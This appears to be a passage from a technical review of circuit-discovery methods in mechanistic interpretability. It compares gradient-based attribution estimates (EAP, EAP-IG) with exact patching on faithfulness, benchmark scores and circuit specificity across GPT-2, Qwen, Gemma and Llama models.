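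As expected, Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than AtP on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.71%, against 18.07% for AtP. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM was slightly better.

Another comparison in the same paper has the opposite result. On 20 prompts for Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6% for heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons before the activation function. That comparison covers all the sampled nodes, not just the top five, so GIM may improve typical scores while distorting the largest ones. Zhang and Wang don't discuss the conflict. When they describe their version of GIM, they mention only the change to the softmax. If they left out the other two changes, neither result tests the whole method.

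## Whether better estimates give more faithful circuits

Researchers often compute attribution scores to find a circuit, which they judge by its faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task well with everything outside the circuit corrupted. More accurate scores often give more faithful circuits, but exact patching sometimes gives a less faithful circuit than an estimate does.

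### From scores to a circuit

Syed and colleagues used the simplest rule, which is to rank all the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top n. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs the task better, but it would leave out the parts of the model that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value because they consider those parts significant to the model's behaviour.

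The top n edges don't always connect the input to the output. Suppose information flows from the token embeddings to head A, from A to head B, and from B to the output, and these three edges score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The top two edges are A to B and B to the output. Head A then has no incoming edge in the circuit, so it receives only corrupted input, and keeping it achieves nothing. Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes, along with nodes that have no outgoing edge. Pruning A leaves B without an incoming edge, so B is pruned too and the circuit is empty.

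They select edges with a greedy search that starts at the output. At each step, it considers only edges that feed a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source node. Every node in the circuit then has a path to the output, but the search can miss the path back to the embeddings, as it would with two edges in the example.

### Computing faithfulness

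To test a circuit, run the model on the clean prompt, but assemble the input to each node v from clean and corrupted contributions:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \to v \,\in\, C} z_u \;+ \sum_{u \to v \,\notin\, C} z_{u,\text{corr}}$$

C is the circuit, and $z_u$ is the output that u computes during this run. It can differ from u's clean output because some of u's own inputs may be corrupted. If $m_C$ is the average metric with the circuit running in this way, normalised faithfulness is

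$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\text{corr}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}$$

where $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{corr}}$ are the full model's averages on the clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0. Scores above 1 and below 0 are possible.

The same faithfulness can mean a weaker version of the behaviour on one task and the opposite behaviour on another. On IOI, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.30 has a faithfulness of 2.27/3.77 = 0.60 and still gives the right name a clearly higher logit. On the gender-bias task, the averages are 0.88 and −3.22, so a faithfulness of 0.60 corresponds to a logit difference of −0.76. That circuit would continue "The nurse said that" with "he", although the full model gives "she" the higher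 logit.

### Scoring edges singly and removing them together

Exact patching measures the effect of corrupting one edge while all the others stay clean, but the faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once. A circuit chosen using estimates that match exact patching perfectly can therefore still be unfaithful.

Suppose two heads, A and B, form an OR gate, so that either one is enough to carry the answer:

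$$m = 3(A + B - AB)$$

Both heads equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, so m falls from 3 to 0. Corrupting either head alone leaves m at 3, so exact patching correctly gives each a score of 0, and a circuit that keeps only high-scoring nodes drops both. With both heads corrupted, m is 0, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.

AtP makes the same mistake, because the slope with respect to A is 3(1 − B), which is 0 on the clean run. If both heads move together from 1 to 0, the slope with respect to A rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Each head then gets a score of −1.5, so both stay in the circuit. That score is wrong as an estimate of the effect of patching one head, but it leads to the right selection. The averaging methods used in practice all move many nodes together, so they may find better circuits partly because they don't estimate the one-node effect.

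Many small effects can also add up. A circuit of 500 edges in GPT-2 small leaves out about 32,000 others. If corrupting each of those lowered the logit difference on IOI by only 0.0001, and the effects were additive, corrupting them all would lower it by 3.2, most of the gap of 3.77.

A search that removes edges one after another handles redundancy better. In the example, once ACDC has removed head A, removing head B lowers m by 3, so ACDC keeps B. This search takes far more forward passes than scoring every edge from a few gradients.

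### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

In their main experiment, Hanna and colleagues scored every edge of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones was faithful. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650, and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

Besides IOI, Greater-Than, gender bias and subject-verb agreement, they used two tasks. In Capital–Country, the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt names another capital. In Hypernymy, it completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", and the corrupted prompt names something from another category. Hypernymy is hard for GPT-2 small, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which it did reasonably well.

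| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at about 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Both trail exact patching up to 500 edges, but pass 0.8 | Best for small circuits |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 for small circuits | No clear lead |
| Capital–Country | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not | Avoids EAP's failure |
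| Hypernymy | With KL divergence, EAP-IG reaches full faithfulness by 2,000 edges; EAP gets halfway | Falls short of EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP-IG with the task metric matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. Its advantage over EAP was largest on subject-verb agreement and Hypernymy.

EAP failed on subject-verb agreement partly because many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so pruning removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning left nothing of EAP's circuits. At 1,000 edges, it left 807 edges for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. EAP also scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low, and a circuit needs that edge for high faithfulness. This fits earlier checks by Nanda and by Marks and colleagues, who both found single gradients unreliable at that layer. In this case the error comes from the gradient estimate, and averaging gradients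 corrects it.

On IOI, averaging gradients didn't help. Exact patching gave much better circuits than either estimate when the loss was based on the logit difference, but not when it was the KL divergence. So the choice of metric mattered more on this task than the number of gradients.

Exact patching has no approximation error, so it would do best on every task if accuracy alone determined faithfulness, but it does worse than EAP-IG on Hypernymy. Exact patching may have missed redundant edges because it scores edges one at a time. Or, as Hanna and colleagues suggest, EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer, which would make its circuit perform well while misrepresenting the model. Faithfulness can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't test whether a circuit is complete, meaning that it includes every important component.

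In tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two visibly differed. Exact patching needed more compute than was available for these models, so it remains unclear how far either estimate falls short of it there.

#### Which scores improved

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether EAP-IG gives better circuits because its scores are closer to the exact effects. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, and EAP's correlation was lower. But the difference between the two methods' average errors was much smaller than the errors themselves, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the ranking from exact patching than EAP-IG's was.

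The ranking of all edges matters little, because most edges never enter a small circuit. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG overlapped more with exact patching than EAP did, but it had no general advantage further down the ranking. The Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme scores, which may be why it was higher for EAP-IG while the rank correlation was higher for EAP. Averaging the gradients therefore seems to correct a few important scores rather than the scores in general.

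### A circuit with the right nodes and no faithfulness

Before this work, researchers often judged a method by how many components its circuits shared with one found by hand. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding one for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

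A circuit can include the right heads and still lack the edges that carry the information those heads need. The same problem appeared on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits of about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but were much less faithful. High overlap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is faithful.

Overlap is more informative when it is very high or very low. When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, node overlap and faithfulness were correlated at 0.86. But the Capital–Country and Hypernymy circuits had an overlap of 0.58, and the Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, while the Capital–Country circuit had only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger, which probably helps it do other tasks.

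### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger models. Besides GPT-2 small, it includes Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of ARC.

They compute faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and summarise the resulting curve with two numbers:

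$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. Edges are selected by signed score for CPR and by the absolute value of the score for CMD.

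The table gives CMD first and CPR second. EAP-IG on inputs blends the token embeddings, while EAP-IG on activations blends one layer at a time. Both use five steps.

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 2.01 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.02 / 2.28 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.03 / 1.91 | 0.01 / 1.58 | 0.49 / 1.19 |
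| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.05 / 1.28 | 0.04 / 3.70 | 0.02 / 2.09 | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 1.90 | 0.01 / 1.51 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 1.01 | 0.00 / 0.97 | – |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 1.09 | 0.04 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.92 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.05 / 1.31 | 0.02 / 1.55 | 0.05 / 1.34 | – |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.14 / 1.09 | 0.11 / 1.34 | – |
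| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.04 / 1.70 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.30 / 0.71 | – |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.63 | – |

On CPR, EAP-IG on inputs beats EAP in all eleven rows. Its advantage on CMD is small, with an average of 0.070 against 0.082 for EAP. EAP-IG on activations has the best or joint-best CMD in six rows, but it averages 0.089 because it does badly on ARC in Llama-3.1.

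A circuit can have a high CPR and still behave differently from the model. On IOI in Gemma-2, a CPR of 3.70 means that the circuit's logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes, was nearly four times that of the full model. Selecting by signed score leaves out the parts that lower the logit difference.

CMD gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP gets on IOI in GPT-2 small. Two methods can therefore get nearly equal scores even if they differ greatly in the range Hanna and colleagues care about. On this task and model, Hanna and colleagues found a wide gap between exact patching and the estimates in circuits of up to 1,000 edges, about 3% of the model.

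Some scores also differ between the public and private test sets. On ARC challenge, the CPR of EAP-IG on inputs falls from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, where random circuits score 0.25. Its CMD stays at 0.22. Both sets contain 586 questions from the same source, so such a large drop in CPR is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### When exact patching does badly

Exact patching has the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD is far worse than that of every gradient method in the table. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples for it, and it scores each edge independently.

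Redundancy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. EAP also scores edges independently, and its CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 is 0.16, against 0.49 for exact patching. Mueller and colleagues also tested uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep while corrupting many of them together. This should handle redundancy better than scoring edges one at a time, but its CMD only matched that of EAP-IG on inputs for IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and was worse for MCQA in Qwen-2.5 (0.20 against 0.14).

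They also trained a small transformer to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance, so they could measure how often a method ranks an edge from the true circuit above one from outside it. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG on inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG on activations 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28. Too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, close to EAP's score, so the test may contain a sign error, though that is a guess. Until someone explains the result, it is poor evidence that exact effects are misleading.

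#### Selection and the type of corruption

Mueller and colleagues found the top-n rule good enough for all the attribution methods above, but Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from greedy search. The benchmark's measures may not show this difference, because disconnected edges are mainly a problem in small circuits.

The values used for scoring matter more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28 when the scores used each node's average activation instead of its value on a matched prompt. The test also corrupts edges with matched prompts, so scores from matched prompts estimate the effects that the test depends on. The comparison shows that it helps to score and test with the same kind of values, but not that matched prompts are better for every purpose.

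### The same circuit for different tasks

A circuit can be faithful without revealing anything particular to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for two other properties. A circuit is consistent if most of the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it reduces performance on its own task more than on others.

They used six tasks, including IOI, addition and ARC, and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the nodes with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of nodes kept for at least half of its examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own circuit, minus the average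 drop when they remove another task's circuit.

| Nodes and method | Median reuse across examples | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while those made of neurons were specific but not consistent. Few neurons were reused at any circuit size. The top 10% contains 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so the 3.9% that recurred amounts to only about 900 to 1,400. Removing these neurons still usually did far more damage than removing an equal number at random, except on IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

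SAE features didn't combine the two advantages. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Heads and MLPs have low specificity largely because every task uses some of the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work, such as storing knowledge. They also consider that overlap may reflect reusable mechanisms rather than a failure of circuit discovery.

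Their test may also understate specificity. They scored nodes by the contrast between clean and corrupted prompts, but tested circuits by setting the nodes to zero, which also removes general computation that both prompts need. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions using average values instead of zeros, but this also removes information that both prompts share. Hanna and colleagues used corrupted values with edge circuits in GPT-2 small and found cross-task faithfulness near zero for most pairs of unrelated tasks. The two results are compatible because Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, rather than whether removing it does damage.

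Circuits also depend on the method used to find them, and the gradient estimates contribute to this. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits of heads and MLPs had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. On single examples, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores averaged 0.36, so they can't both be close to the order that exact patching would give. Li and Subramani didn't run exact patching, which could have shown which method was further off.

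Low reuse among neurons is harder to explain by estimation error alone, because both methods found it. The model may use partly different neurons for different examples, so that a task has no single neuron-level circuit. Li and Subramani suggest treating a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs. A researcher could then report how often each node appears instead of classifying it as inside or outside the circuit.

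### Rankings without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the instability to the input pairs. It cites earlier findings that different corruptions lead to different circuits, and that a circuit found with one sentence template may not work on paraphrases. Exact patching would have the same problem, because changing the corrupted prompt changes the effect being measured. The remedy is to choose a pair that isolates the detail of interest, or to compare the results from several pairs.

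Their alternative, spectral circuit analysis, ranks units without any corrupted prompts. It works as follows:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and average the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over each prompt's paraphrases.
2. In each layer, stack the 100 average gradients for the attention heads, and separately for the MLP. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
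3. Score each unit by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how well the gradients of its group agree across prompts.

The idea is that gradients for paraphrases share the directions that belong to the task and differ in those that belong to the wording.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, spectral analysis ranked attention heads broadly as well as EAP-IG did. On IOI, the top ten heads from each method were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. On three tasks, including one on gendered pronouns, spectral analysis needed about 20 to 40 heads to account for 80% of the effect, whereas EAP-IG needed 5 to 15.

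These comparisons don't show that patching-based scores are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues judge every ranking by patching its top heads with values from matched prompts, and EAP-IG does as well or better by that test on most tasks. The test also measures how good a ranking is, not how much it changes when the prompts change. Their method still requires some prompt design. They wrote paraphrase templates for each task and checked them against fixed rules, and many of the losses still compare a right answer with a chosen wrong one. They describe their method as a complement to patching, not a replacement for it.

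Their comparison across tasks gives some evidence that general and task-specific parts coexist. They restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a chosen set of units and measured the change in the target logit difference. A set of nine units, mostly in early layers, improved all twelve tasks. Two heads in later layers improved only the two Greater-Than tasks, by 0.32 and 0.40, and made the other ten worse, mostly by small amounts. Some heads in GPT-2 small therefore seem specific to a kind of task, and a circuit dominated by shared MLP layers would obscure this.
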